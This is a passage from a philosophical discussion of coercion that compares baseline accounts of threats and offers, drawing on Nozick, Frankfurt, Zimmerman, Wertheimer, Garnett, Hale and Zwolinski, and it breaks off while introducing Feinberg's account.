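In the Saturday shift example, last year's practice sets a higher baseline than the contract, so the employer's proposal is a threat. The same proposal could have been an offer if the employer had never paid a bonus. Under this rule, someone who has given gifts in the past can't make them conditional without threatening the person who has come to expect them.

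The rule also makes the verdict depend on what the recipient prefers, which is hard to accept in the addict's case. A second customer of the same supplier might be desperate to give up and would rather the supplier refused him. He prefers the morally required course, so under the rule the same words that threaten the first customer are only an offer to him, even though he will suffer just as badly without the drug.

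Stevens would drop the moralized baseline. He argues that if it mattered, it should affect whether we call blackmail a threat. Suppose one blackmailer says she will tell the newspapers about an affair, which she ought not to do, and another says she will tell the police about an attempt to pervert the course of justice, which is arguably her duty. We call both proposals threats. Stevens concludes that the slave-owner is making only an offer, and that the wrongness of the proposal should not lead us to reclassify it. He then has to explain how an offer can coerce.

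### Subtracting the proposer's contribution

The price-rise example that Zimmerman used against baselines drawn from past practice comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose the only merchant in town raises the price of an article, so that a customer who refuses the new price goes without it. Under Nozick's rule, the rise is still a threat because she prefers the old price, but on Frankfurt's view it is merely a less attractive offer than before.

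Frankfurt proposed comparing the recipient's position with what it would have been if the proposer had not intervened at all. Without the merchant's goods, the customer would have her money and no article, which is also her position if she refuses, so the proposal is an offer at any price. The robber is still making a threat, because without his intervention the passer-by would walk home unharmed. The slave also faces a threat, because the owner's intervention is the beating, and without it the slave would go unharmed. Reaching this verdict doesn't require any claim about what the owner ought to do.

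Without the supplier's contribution the addict would have no drugs, so on this baseline even the usual supplier is making an offer. Stevens accepts this and thinks the supplier has simply cancelled his old terms and announced new ones. He concedes that his own definition, which uses the old terms as the baseline, has the awkward result that any monopolist who raises a price makes a throffer (a combined threat and offer).

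Subtraction can give the wrong answer when someone proposes to stop doing something welcome. For example, a parent tells a child that there will be no pocket money if the bad behaviour continues. The parent's intervention is handing over the money. Without it the child has none, so a child who keeps misbehaving is no worse off than without the intervention. Subtraction therefore makes the proposal an offer, though any child would recognise it as a threat. Stevens gives the opposite case of a magistrate who says he will not fine an offender if she pleads guilty. Here the intervention is the fine. Without it she pays nothing, so subtraction makes the proposal a threat even if, as Stevens supposes, it is really an offer to spare her a penalty.

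Frankfurt saw that withholding a benefit can be a threat if three conditions hold. The recipient must depend on the proposer for the benefit, need it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and face an unfair or improper price. By these conditions, the addict's usual supplier does make a threat if the addict needs the drugs and can't get them elsewhere, because beating someone up is an improper price. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), from the same course, describes Frankfurt's test case for dependence, a traveller whose magic boots can carry him instantly out of a highwayman's reach. The highwayman does not have this traveller in his power, because the traveller can avoid the penalty without paying.

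Stevens has a counterexample to the condition about need. Suppose a man owes a woman a million dollars and says he will repay it only if she does something for him. She may live comfortably without the money, but he is still threatening not to pay her. The condition about price also has a counterexample. Suppose an employee is embezzling from her firm and could not easily find another job. Her boss tells her he will sack her if she carries on. Honesty is not an improper price for keeping a job, but he is still threatening her.

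Frankfurt's conditions also require the moral judgement that subtraction seemed to avoid, because we have to know which prices are fair to decide whether the supplier is threatening the addict or just naming his price. The Saturday shift raises a similar problem. If we subtract only the bonus, the worker has £30,000 and the employer is making an offer. The three conditions could change that verdict, depending on whether he needs the £500 and whether it is unfair to require a Saturday's work for a payment the contract calls discretionary.

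### Letting the recipient's preferences decide throughout

In 1986 the philosopher Michael Gorr questioned the last part of Nozick's rule, asking why the recipient's preferences should matter less when the predictive and moralized baselines agree than when they diverge. He favoured letting those preferences decide in every case. This removes an odd feature of Nozick's account, in which a person's preferences have no influence unless the baselines diverge, and then settle the matter.

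People can want almost anything, however. A worker might like to draw his salary without working, and a household might like free electricity. Measured against those wishes, an employer who says he will sack workers who shirk is making a threat, and so is a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay. Yet both are doing what everyone expects and most people consider permissible. If every wish counts, nearly every commercial proposal becomes a threat, because the buyer would always be better off getting the goods for free.

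The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describe two limits Gorr set on which preferences count. First, the preferences must concern things the proposer might do, not things he might fail to do. A shopkeeper who doesn't give his stock away has omitted to do something, so the customer's wish for free goods doesn't count. Second, Gorr excludes a recipient's wish that someone not act if the only reason for it is that the act would prevent something else the recipient wants. The *Notes* suggest that these limits probably don't exclude the sacking or the disconnection.

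Gorr's account counts at least one strange case as coercive, and he accepted this result. Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's habit of watching television, and Smith offers to give it up for a fee. Gorr would call this coercive because Jones wants Smith to stop and Smith will carry on unless Jones pays. But Smith was going to watch television anyway and has every right to, and Jones had no way of stopping him before the proposal, so it is hard to see what Jones has lost. The case might be different if Smith had taken up television to annoy Jones into paying, but then the objection would be to what Smith did before the proposal, not to its falling short of Jones's wishes.

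### The island employer

Zimmerman revises the account to cover that kind of earlier conduct. He keeps a factual baseline and concedes that the slave-owner is making a genuine offer, since the slave would rather have the chance to avoid a beating than not. He adds a second comparison to explain why the offer is coercive. The slave would much prefer a starting position in which he is free, and the owner prevents him from having it.

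Zimmerman requires that this preferred alternative be feasible and that the proposer actively prevent the recipient from reaching it. In his example, two factory owners on an island offer jobs far worse than those on the mainland. One kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach, and the next day offers him a job as the alternative to starving. The other had no part in the kidnapping but sees the man's plight and makes the same proposal. Zimmerman holds that both owners exploit the man, but that only the kidnapper coerces him.

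The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version in which the employer keeps a destitute person on the island by preventing anyone from building boats. Suppose starving is worth 0 to her, the island job 10 and a mainland job 40 (the figures are invented). Without the proposal she would starve, so on the predictive baseline it is an offer, because accepting leaves her 10 better off and refusing leaves her no worse off. If the employer stopped interfering with the boats, she could take a mainland job. Compared with that, refusing the island job leaves her 40 worse off, and even accepting it leaves her 30 worse off.

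The employer need not have put her on the island. Zimmerman counts a slave-owner's proposal as coercive even if he bought the slave from someone else, as long as he now stops the slave from freeing himself. He also counts the proposal of a man who removes the lifejacket from a boat, knowing that the passenger can't swim, and demands her life savings for an easy rescue after the boat capsizes.

Prevention is harder to define when the proposer acts through a market. If a trader quietly buys up all the penicillin and then sells it to an infected patient at an outrageous price, Zimmerman is inclined to say that the trader coerces the patient. If an accident destroys everyone else's stock and the same trader charges the same price, he sees only exploitation. The patient's position is the same in both cases, so Zimmerman's judgment depends on how the trader came to have the only supply.

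Intention may also matter. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who charge a suspect with trafficking heroin and later offer to accept a guilty plea to possession. One believes she can prove trafficking and thinks of the bargain only afterwards. The other knows her case is weak and brings the heavier charge to frighten the suspect into a plea. Both prosecutors prevent the suspect from being free of charges, but Zimmerman thinks only the second makes a coercive offer. This is because the second would not have charged him with trafficking except to make him vulnerable, whereas the first would have done so anyway.

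An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's article raised a pair of cases that troubled him more. In one, a man steals a car that its owner needs to earn a living, then offers to return it if she performs a disagreeable task. In the other, she stole the car from him years earlier, and he takes it back before making the same proposal. In both, he removes her from the position she prefers. If he coerces her only in the first case, the difference must lie in who has a right to the car, which is the kind of consideration Zimmerman wanted to keep out of his account. He admitted he was unsure about the second case, and added that we might have to give up a few intuitions to keep a good theory.

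Lawrence Alexander replied in 1983 that Zimmerman's conditions count far too many wage offers as coercive. Employers could give all their capital to their workers, who would presumably prefer that to their present position. By keeping the capital, employers "prevent" this, so practically every wage offer would be coercive. Zimmerman can answer that refusing to give someone something is different from preventing them from getting it, a distinction he had already drawn. But an employer who calls the police when workers occupy the factory is actively stopping them from having it. To deny that this is prevention, we would probably have to say that the factory belongs to the employer, which brings back the question of rights from the car example.

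In Zimmerman's treatment of wages, whether an offer is coercive also depends on whether we remove one act or a whole practice from the baseline. In a perfectly competitive market every employer pays the same wage for the same work, so if we remove one employer's offer, the worker can get an identical one from another employer and is no better off. We could find the individual offer coercive only if we removed the whole practice of offering the market wage and supposed that a better system would replace it. Nozick preferred to remove a single act when judging a threat of punishment, because nobody knows what a world without any punishment would be like. Zimmerman replies that this ignorance is the only objection to removing a whole practice, so we could remove one if we knew what would replace it.

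### Where the coercion lies

A common reply to Zimmerman is that the island employer coerces the islander by blocking the boats, not by offering her a job. She would be just as stuck without the offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the disagreement may be more verbal than substantive, since both sides agree that the employer coerced her at some point.

A practical reason to prefer the reply is that she starves if the employer withdraws the offer and goes on blocking the boats, but can go home if he stops blocking them and keeps the offer open. Anyone acting on her behalf would therefore want to stop the hindrance and leave the offer in place. Zimmerman can still point out that the hindrance explains what is wrong with her contract, and that the employer shouldn't be able to enforce it by pleading that he only made her an offer. But we can accept both points without calling the offer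 coercive.

The same reply applies to Stevens's argument that offers can coerce. He imagines a highwayman who points a gun at a traveller and says, "I am going to kill you." Some time later, with the gun still at her head, he says, "Your money or your life." By then she expects to die, so the new proposal improves her prospects and counts as an offer. Stevens finds no moral difference between this man and an ordinary highwayman, and concludes that if threats can coerce, so can offers. He is right that the delay doesn't excuse the highwayman, but it makes the proposal an offer only because his baseline begins just before the second sentence. If the baseline begins before the highwayman drew his gun, the traveller would otherwise have kept both her money and her life, so the whole episode is a threat.

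Some philosophers, Alan Wertheimer most prominently, set the baseline by the recipient's rights instead.

The table below applies the baselines to the main cases. It assumes that the supplier ought not to sell drugs, that the merchant may charge what he likes, that the child has no right to pocket money and that the employer has no right to block the boats. It also assumes that the addict and the customer cannot buy elsewhere. "Without the intervention" is Frankfurt's subtraction before he adds his three conditions. It removes only what the proposal is about, such as the job on the island. "Without the hindrance" is Zimmerman's second comparison taken alone. Where it gives "threat" and the predictive baseline gives "offer", Zimmerman would call the proposal a coercive offer. Gorr's view has no column because its verdicts depend on which wishes he would count.

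In every column, the addict, merchant and parent cases get the same verdict. Yet Stevens, like many people, thinks the merchant makes an offer and the parent makes a threat, so none of these baselines matches both judgments. Perhaps the difference is that the parent withholds the money as a penalty, while the merchant only wants more for his goods.

| Case | Predictive baseline | Moralized baseline | Nozick's preference rule | Without the intervention | Without the hindrance |
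|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber demands valuables | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Salesman sells a holiday | Offer | Offer | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| Owner will spare the slave a daily beating for a task | Offer | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Usual supplier demands an assault from the addict | Threat | Offer | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| Stranger demands the same after the supplier's arrest | Offer | Offer | Offer | Offer | Offer |
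| Only merchant in town raises his price | Threat | Offer | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| Parent will stop pocket money for bad behaviour | Threat | Offer | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| Debtor nobody expects to pay will repay for a favour | Offer | Threat | Threat | Offer | Threat |
| Island employer blocks boats and offers a poor job | Offer | Threat | Threat | Offer | Threat |

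## Should the comparison be with what would happen or with what ought to happen?

Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) gives the most influential account with a moralized baseline. He studied how American law treats contracts, criminal defences, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to medical treatment, and argued that the same two-part test underlies all of them. A proposal coerces the recipient if refusing it would leave her worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable alternative to giving in. He called these two parts the proposal prong and the choice prong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the proposal prong often depends on whether the proposer is threatening to violate the recipient's rights.

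A robber who demands money at gunpoint satisfies both prongs. A surgeon who offers to amputate a diseased leg for a fair fee satisfies only the choice prong. The patient will die without the operation, but the surgeon is not threatening to take anything the patient has a right to. If the contract in the Saturday case had guaranteed the £500, the employer's message would have been a threat, which satisfies the proposal prong. But it probably would not have satisfied the choice prong, and so would not have been coercion, because the worker could have stayed at home and claimed the money afterwards.

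The choice prong depends on what the coercer demands as well as what he threatens. Kiener points out that someone may not be entitled to kill a person to save his flowers from being trampled, but may well be entitled to damage a car to save his own arm. Zimmerman's threshold depends only on how much better it is for the recipient to comply, so a terrible enough threat will always meet it. Under Wertheimer's test, however, someone with an overwhelming incentive to kill a stranger may still have a duty to refuse.

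### Different baselines for different purposes

In *Remarks on Coercion and Exploitation* (1997), Wertheimer lists 23 short cases and sorts them by several features, including the two baselines. The table shows five of the cases.

| Proposal | Does refusing leave the recipient worse off than before? | Does refusing leave the recipient worse off than she has a right to be? |
|---|---|---|
| A man will break a shopkeeper's windows unless she hires him to collect her rubbish for an exorbitant fee | Yes | Yes |
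| A firm that will close unless it cuts labour costs will keep a worker only at lower pay | Yes | No |
| A prosecutor will accept a plea to a lesser charge of homicide, and will otherwise try the defendant for the graver one | Yes | No |
| A passer-by will save a drowning woman for $10,000 | No | Yes, if he has a duty to save her for nothing |
| A surgeon will perform a life-saving amputation for a fair fee | No | No |

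The two baselines give different results for the three cases in the middle. The worker loses pay she was getting but has no right to demand from a failing firm. The drowning woman had no reason to expect a rescue, but she may have a right to one.

Wertheimer's book also includes a third way to set the baseline. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a university course handout, calls his three tests statistical, moral and phenomenological. The first two give the predictive and moralized baselines, while the third depends on how the proposal seems to the recipient. A drowning woman who has given up hope will see the demand for $10,000 as an offer. If she has seen the passer-by wade in and assumes she is safe, the same demand may feel like a threat.

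Wertheimer did not think any one of these tests was always right. In one of his cases, a child will die without expensive surgery, and a millionaire will pay for it if the mother becomes his mistress. According to the handout, he held that whether this is a threat or an offer depends on which test we choose, so there is no single right answer.

Wertheimer also thinks the right standard could vary with the reason for asking. In an example he takes from Frankfurt, the police threaten to beat a prisoner, who then confesses and incriminates his accomplices. A court may exclude the confession because the police coerced it, while the accomplices deny that he was coerced into betraying them. Wertheimer thinks both may be right, because the court is deciding what pressure makes a confession unfit as evidence, while the accomplices are deciding what pressure excuses a man for breaking his promise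 to keep quiet.

Kiener gives a similar example, in which someone threatens to break your window unless you do what he wants. The threat may be enough to show that he is interfering with you wrongfully, but it would not excuse you if you killed someone to save the window. It also might not cancel your consent to a contract, because you might have been able to refuse and make him pay for the glass.

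If "coerced" varies in meaning this way, an argument can easily switch from one meaning to another. Suppose someone argues that coerced agreements are not binding, that poverty coerces a woman into becoming a surrogate mother for $10,000, and that her agreement is therefore not binding. The first claim is plausible if coercion means a threat to violate someone's rights, but the second uses the word to mean desperate circumstances. The first claim is less plausible in that sense, because the amputation patient's circumstances are desperate too, yet Wertheimer sees no reason to release her from her agreement to pay the surgeon.

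The baseline can also change without anyone noticing. *Payment in challenge studies*, an article on paying medical research volunteers, attributes to Wertheimer the view that a coercive proposal would leave someone worse off than they "would otherwise be". It concludes that payment can hardly be coercive, since volunteers gain an option and can always decline. This change of baseline makes no difference if the researchers owe the volunteers nothing. But suppose a hospital has a duty to treat a patient but usually neglects patients like him, and now offers treatment only if he joins a trial. If he refuses, he will be no worse off than he would otherwise be, but worse off than he ought to be.

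Wertheimer came to think that less depends on the definition of coercion than philosophers had supposed. He wrote that we can settle what people have a right to before calling anything coercion, or we can identify coercion by its factual features and then decide whether it makes an agreement invalid. Either way, somebody has to decide whether the worker in the Saturday case had a right to his bonus.

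### The case for moralizing

Michael Garnett's *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018) uses a pair of cases to set out the argument for comparing with what ought to happen. A customer urgently needs a medicine. In the first case, a private pharmacist sells it to him for $50, a reasonable price that he can easily afford. In the second, a publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the medicine for free, demands a $50 bribe. The customer has little choice but to pay in both cases, yet only the bribe seems to be coercion, and he can justifiably demand back only the bribe. The obvious explanation is that he had a right to free medicine only in the second case.

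The predictive baseline also distinguishes the two pharmacists, but only while bribes are rare. If every public pharmacist in the country demanded $50, the demand would count as an offer, just as the slave-owner's proposal does when the beatings are daily.

Garnett concedes that a moral difference always comes with some factual difference. Here, the factual difference is that the public pays one pharmacist's salary. A moralizer argues that this fact matters only because it gives the customer a right to the medicine.

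In Kiener's example, one employer tells an employee to sleep with him or lose her job, and another tells her to do her work or lose her job. Many people would call only the first proposal coercive. If she has been neglecting her work for months without anyone objecting, both proposals are threats under the predictive baseline, because she would otherwise have kept the job. Under the moralized baseline, only the first is a threat, since she has no right to keep a job she isn't doing.

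Moralizers also doubt that anything in the victim's mind could distinguish coercion. On an older view, coercion overcomes the victim's will and so makes her action involuntary. The legal scholar John Lawrence Hill (1997), in *Moralized Theories of Coercion*, argues that this is a figure of speech. Someone who hands her purse to a robber has chosen the better of two options and acted on her choice, which is all that voluntary action normally requires. Her bad options may be a reason to excuse her, but they don't make her choice less voluntary. If Hill is right, it is natural to distinguish coercion by the victim's rights instead, although he criticises that approach too.

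Stevens's point about blackmail remains a difficulty. A blackmailer who threatens to report a real crime is threatening to do something permissible, and her victim has no right to her silence. According to Kiener, some moralizers reply that it may be permissible to report the crime but not to offer silence in exchange for meeting an unrelated demand. This reply implies that her proposal is illegitimate, as they want, but the moralized baseline no longer explains why, because the victim would be no worse off than he ought to be if she reported him.

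### Assuming the rights in dispute

The most common complaint about the moralized baseline is that it is circular. Wertheimer's test requires us to know whether a proposal wrongs someone before we can say whether it is coercive, so we can't use the test to find out whether the proposal wrongs them. Hill reports that Wertheimer accepted this and answered that a purely factual theory would be more attractive if anyone could make one work.

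The circle is a bigger problem in some cases than in others. We can find out what the public pharmacist must do by reading the rules of her job, without relying on the concept of coercion. The drowning case is harder because people who disagree about whether the passer-by has a duty to rescue the woman will also disagree about whether he is coercing her, and examining his proposal more closely will not settle the disagreement. The circle is worst when the right itself depends on coercion. If people have a right to whatever they acquired without coercing anyone, we need to know who has coerced whom before we can say who has which rights.

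Hill also objects to how Wertheimer tries to keep coercion connected to the will. Wertheimer says that coerced people act against their will in the sense that the proposal violates principles they accept or should accept. Hill thinks Wertheimer wavers between the two, and that both have problems. Suppose a woman sincerely believes that her husband may confiscate her wages. If the principles she accepts are the ones that count, he does not coerce her by threatening to do it. If the principles she should accept count instead, he does coerce her, but the explanation no longer depends on what she actually wills.

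Hill also doubts whether the theory gives any guidance if the court and the accomplices can both be right about the confession. Wertheimer would answer that moral questions need not be vague or subjective. Each side may have a definite answer to its own question. But then the theory only identifies which moral questions to ask, and we still have to do most of the work of answering them.

### Lawful punishment

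On the moralized baseline, a government that threatens drunk drivers with a penalty they would deserve does not coerce them, because it isn't threatening to leave them worse off than they ought to be. William Edmundson drew attention to this consequence, which Nozick had also noticed. Yet philosophers since Aquinas have treated law enforcement as a standard example of coercion. Similarly, Kiener reports that opponents of moralizing consider a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" to be as coercive as a robber, though the officer's threat is legitimate.

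Some moralizers, including Wertheimer, accept that coercion can be justified. One way to allow for this is to weaken the test, so that a threat is coercive if the threatened act is of a kind that normally wrongs people. A threat to lock someone up would then be coercive even when it is justified overall. But Garnett shows that this test would cover too much. Suppose a householder won't let a visitor into her walled garden until he signs a contract. She is restricting his movements, which normally calls for some justification, but this is no reason to think the contract is invalid. If such a restriction were enough for coercion, we could no longer infer that an agreement isn't binding because it was coerced, and supporting that inference is one of the main reasons for moralizing the concept.

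Edmundson instead accepts the surprising conclusion that just laws, fairly enforced, are not coercive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he reasons that people are always subject to necessities such as hunger, cold and the need for protection. A good criminal law adds some necessities and removes others, but leaves people free to do anything morally permissible, so its threats may not need special scrutiny.

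The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that a state can use the same police and prisons to enforce just laws or unjust ones. Unlike the weather, a state can also single people out and change its aims. This seems to me a good reason to have a word for the technique, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. Someone who sees officers dragging her neighbours out of their house has reason to be alarmed before she knows which law they are enforcing.

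### Can coercion explain why an act is wrong?

If coercion means threatening to violate someone's rights, then calling an act wrong because it was coercive seems to get the explanation backwards, since the act is coercive because it is wrong. People who define coercion this way can reply that the word is still informative. Murder is wrongful by definition, but someone who accuses a person of murder is saying much more than that the person did something wrong. Likewise, saying that a seller coerced a buyer identifies the kind of wrong he did and suggests that she can have her money back.

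This answers the charge that the concept of coercion is redundant, but it limits how the concept can be used. Someone who must show that a tax is unjust before calling it coercive cannot then argue that the tax is unjust because it is coercive. Garnett acknowledges this as a drawback of the moralized account, since it keeps coercion from being a basic idea in a moral or political theory.

Some philosophers suggest that a threat is wrong because the threatened act is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two possible exceptions. It may sometimes be right to threaten nuclear retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out, and blackmail can be wrong even when the threatened act is permissible. Stephen White has a different explanation, which covers blackmail. He argues that the coercer, by making his act depend on what the victim does, makes her responsible for preventing it, and that she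 often should not have to bear this responsibility.

### A wrong and a bad

Garnett's solution is that people use the word "coercion" for two concepts. The first is a kind of wrong. Calling something coercion in this sense supports the conclusion that the coercer acted wrongly, that we should not fully blame the victim for what she did, or that we should not hold her to what she agreed to. Garnett accepts a moralized account of this concept. The second is something bad in a person's life, having to serve someone else's purposes, and whether this happens to her does not depend on her rights.

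He compares this with two ways of thinking about autonomy, as a good and as a right. A child whose parents make her eat her broccoli misses out on the good of deciding for herself, although they may be justified in insisting. An adult forced to eat broccoli would miss out on the same good, and whoever forced her would also violate her right to decide.

Three of his cases seem coercive to many people but are not coercive on a moralized account. A woman tells her boyfriend, who can't imagine a worthwhile life without her, that she will leave unless he cuts his ties with his religious community. A man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the market price, to a buyer who is not responsible for his poverty. A man who often drinks and drives obeys a new law he opposes, to avoid a fair penalty. On plausible assumptions, nobody is violating these people's rights or threatening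 to, yet each is under pressure to do what someone else wants.

Garnett argues that the loss of options is not what makes this bad. He imagines a prisoner so used to jail that the thought of release terrifies her. During a riot, another inmate threatens to beat her up unless she escapes, and she does. The inmate has coerced her, but she now has far more options than before. Because he did take away the option of staying safely in jail, Garnett adds the case of a highwayman who, unknown to anybody, would have had a fatal heart attack if his victim had refused to pay. The victim could have kept his money and come to no harm, so he lost no options, but the highwayman still coerced him into handing it over.

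What these victims share, he argues, is subjection to another person's will. When this works by arranging someone's options, it has three conditions:

1. The person acts because she believes it is her only way to avoid something bad enough to pass a certain threshold.
2. Someone else got her to act by making this belief true, or by giving her the belief if it is false.
3. The other person's reasons for wanting her to act are not all reasons that move her.

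The last condition is meant to exclude help. If you give a painkiller to someone in agony so that she will take it and feel better, you and she have the same aim. If you also want to test a new drug on her and she doesn't care about the test, she is serving your purposes in that respect.

The kidney seller meets all three conditions. He sells because he would otherwise starve, the buyer's offer made the sale his only way to avoid that, and the buyer wants a kidney while the seller wants to eat. The sale may still improve the seller's life overall. Garnett adds that if the buyer paid $1 million, it would be much harder to say that he exploited the seller, but he would have subjected the seller to his will just as much.

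On Garnett's view, a person can also be coerced without being subject to another's will. Suppose a corrupt customs official threatens to seize a rich traveller's necktie, which would cost $110 to replace, unless he pays a $100 bribe. The traveller pays. He could easily have stood up to the official, so he was never subject to the official's will, but Garnett thinks the official wronged him by coercing him and that he has a claim to his $100. This is hard to reconcile with Wertheimer's choice prong, because letting the tie go looks like a reasonable alternative. To reach Garnett's verdict, we would have to read that prong as a test of whether the traveller was entitled to pay and then recover the money.

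The concept that marks something as bad uses a threshold set by the recipient's own beliefs, so it doesn't require us to choose between what would happen and what ought to happen. Someone who has always lived in luxury, and finds an average income unthinkable, could therefore be coerced by a threat to reduce her to one. Garnett accepts this, and he also accepts that a poor man who had come to value poverty would not be coerced by the offer for his kidney. Lukes would want to know how the man came to value it. Garnett can partly answer this, because he counts manipulating or indoctrinating someone into wanting what you want as another way of subjecting them to your will.

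The distinction lets us say that a just penalty for drunk driving wrongs nobody but is still, in one respect, bad for the people it deters. Jeremy Bentham took a similar view of law in general, though he thought what made it bad was the pain of not being able to do what one wants. The badness of coercion can then be a reason to have fewer laws, even if nobody has shown that a law is unjust. Because of the threshold, however, a small enough penalty coerces nobody. A parking fine might make a wealthy driver move her car without subjecting her to the state's will.

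### Do markets coerce?

Markets are a hard test for either baseline, because people who disagree about markets often disagree about what rights people have. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), a reply to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, the legal theorist Robert Hale argued that the state coerces people when it protects property. Defenders of laissez-faire counted state interference with the market as coercion, but not the mere protection of property.

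His argument starts from the fact that owning something means having a right, enforced by the state, to exclude others from it. Suppose a hungry man with no land or money lives in a town full of bread. If he takes a loaf without its owner's consent, the police will stop him. They will also keep him off other people's fields if he tries to grow his own food there. The owners will sell him bread, but to get the money he has to work for someone who has some. We would normally say that hunger makes him take the job, but the law's threat is also part of what makes him work, because he wouldn't need the job if the law allowed him to take the bread.

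Hale thought that workers coerce employers too. An employer needs labour, the law does not let him force anyone to supply it, and workers can withhold it until he pays more. On this view, high and low wages both result from coercion, and the terms depend on how much pressure each side can put on the other.

The defenders of laissez-faire measured coercion against a world in which everyone's property is secure. Hale measures it against one in which the state doesn't enforce the owner's right. As with Zimmerman's competitive wages, the result depends on how much we remove. The hungry man would eat tonight if the police ignored one theft, but the baker might stop baking if they ignored every theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the related point that a law against stealing takes away one option but makes it possible to accumulate and trade property. So the man may be better off because the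 police protect property in general, even if protecting this loaf makes him worse off.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski criticizes Hale's argument in *Are Markets Coercive?* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, May 2026). He notes that both progressive legal scholars and "post-liberal" conservatives now use the argument against capitalism. He objects that it applies equally to our bodies, because the state also enforces a person's right to keep others from using her kidneys. On Hale's reasoning, if she refuses to donate one to a patient who will die without it, she is coercing the patient, which seems absurd.

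Hale could accept this conclusion, because he did not think that calling something coercive condemned it. He could say that she coerces the patient and is fully justified in doing so. But Zwolinski objects more generally that a concept that applies everywhere can't be used to pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism. If no starting point is better than any other, every enforced right takes something away from somebody. We might call this problem baseline nihilism. Someone who uses Hale's argument to attack low wages has shown only that they result from coercion, and would have to say the same of high wages.

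Zwolinski is equally critical of libertarians who say that voluntary exchange is by definition not coercive. Their definition relies on a moralized baseline that assumes libertarian rights, so it will persuade only people who already accept those rights. It also prevents libertarians from arguing that a competitive market is better than a monopoly because it is less coercive, since by their definition neither involves any coercion.

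His own proposal is to identify coercion without moral judgements, as the restriction of people's options by state-backed power, and then to treat its moral importance as a matter of degree. Coercion matters less when people have more alternatives, when their vital interests are protected and when power is dispersed. So it is a serious concern in a company town, or where there is only one employer, but often not in a competitive market with a decent safety net.

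This account is more useful than either of the views he rejects, but it doesn't fully explain the kidney case. The patient has no alternative and his most vital interest is at stake, so by those two measures the donor's refusal is about as serious as coercion can be. To explain why the refusal is acceptable, we have to add that the donor's claim to her own body outweighs the patient's need. That is a judgement about rights, and someone who thinks property rights are equally strong will want to say the same about the baker.

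Another objection, from a reader commenting on Zwolinski's summary of the article, is that a definition requiring state-backed power leaves out the standard example of coercion, a bandit who says "your money or your life," because no institution backs him. The reader also observed that how coercive something is and how much its coercion matters are different questions, which a single scale could conflate.

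Garnett considers a worker who owns nothing and will probably starve unless he takes a dangerous job at very low pay. The employer is not responsible for his poverty and may be unable to pay more without going out of business. She probably isn't wronging him, so she coerces him only in the sense that marks a bad, not in the sense that marks a wrong. Garnett concludes that defenders of capitalism and their socialist critics may both be right about coercion, and that they still disagree about how much it matters politically that workers' lives go worse in this way. Like Zwolinski, Garnett can explain why competition helps: if a second employer makes an acceptable offer, the worker can turn down either employer and is subject to neither.

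Someone who favors comparing with what ought to happen might object that the worker's poverty is itself unjust, so he is already worse off than he ought to be. Wertheimer answers that it matters who owes him something better. Society may have a duty to improve his position even if this employer does not, and the proposal prong compares his position only with what she owes him.

But even if she does not coerce him, there may be reasons to forbid the deal. In Wertheimer's example, a tug finds a ship in distress and demands far more than the usual fee for a tow. If courts refuse to enforce such bargains, tugs may well ask for a fair fee instead of sailing away, and ships in distress will be better off. The same policy would hurt the worker whose firm can survive only by cutting her pay, because the firm would close. So whichever baseline we use to define coercion, to know whether banning unfair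 terms would help the weaker party, we have to predict what the stronger party would do if it could not impose them.

### What people ordinarily say

Philosophers on both sides claim that their definitions fit our ordinary judgements, and psychologists have studied some of these judgements. In *Moral Judgments and Intuitions about Freedom* (2009), Jonathan Phillips and Joshua Knobe asked people about a ship's captain in a storm. In one version, he throws his cargo overboard because that is the only way to keep the ship from sinking. In the other, he throws his wife overboard for the same reason. People were more willing to agree that he was forced to do it when he threw the cargo, although the storm was equally dangerous in both versions.

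This supports a moral element in the choice prong. People seem to ask whether the captain had an acceptable alternative, and risking the ship may look like one when the only other option is killing his wife. But the experiment is little evidence about the proposal prong, because nobody makes the captain a proposal and the storm violates no rights. Testing that prong would take a pair of cases like the two pharmacists, in which the pressure stays the same and only the recipient's right changes. A sceptic could also say that people who deny he was forced to kill his wife are mainly refusing to excuse him.

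In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (2017), Phillips and Fiery Cushman asked people whether various events were possible, making some answer quickly and others take time to reflect. Those who answered quickly were more likely to call immoral acts impossible. This suggests that when we first consider what someone could have done, we tend to leave out things they shouldn't do. If so, ordinary judgements about what "would otherwise" have happened may include a judgement about what ought to happen, even when nobody intends it.

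Judgements about pressure can also change with hindsight. *When money talks*, a study of how observers judge highly paid clinical trials, describes a drug trial in the French city of Rennes that paid volunteers €1,900. After one of them died and six others went to hospital, many people said the payment had been too high. But the volunteers had felt no more pressure to enrol than if the drug had been harmless.

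Even better evidence of this kind would not tell us which definition to adopt. If people do build moral judgements into the word "forced", a court deciding whether to enforce a contract may want to do the same, because it has to decide what is fair anyway. But a historian studying whether policing became more coercive over a century needs to count arrests and beatings without revising her figures whenever opinion changes about which laws were just.

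## Can coercion be defined without a baseline?

Some philosophers have tried to avoid choosing between the predictive and moralized baselines by defining coercion without a baseline. Their definitions depend on how a proposal affects the recipient's will, or on what the coercer intends or has the power to do.

We can test their accounts on two proposals. A robber points a gun at a woman and says he will shoot her unless she hands over her wallet. A billionaire offers £1 million for the wallet of another woman, who is comfortably off. Both women would be foolish to refuse, but most people would say only the robber coerces anyone.

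### Pressure and bargaining power

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg measured how much pressure a proposal puts on its recipient. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, the coercer threatens to cause, or fail to prevent, something the recipient finds unwelcome, and gives some evidence that the threat is credible. The coercer has also intervened in her situation so that she cannot both refuse and escape the consequence. Whether he coerces her then depends on the "total coercive burden", the pressure that this threat and demand create, given her fears and dislikes.

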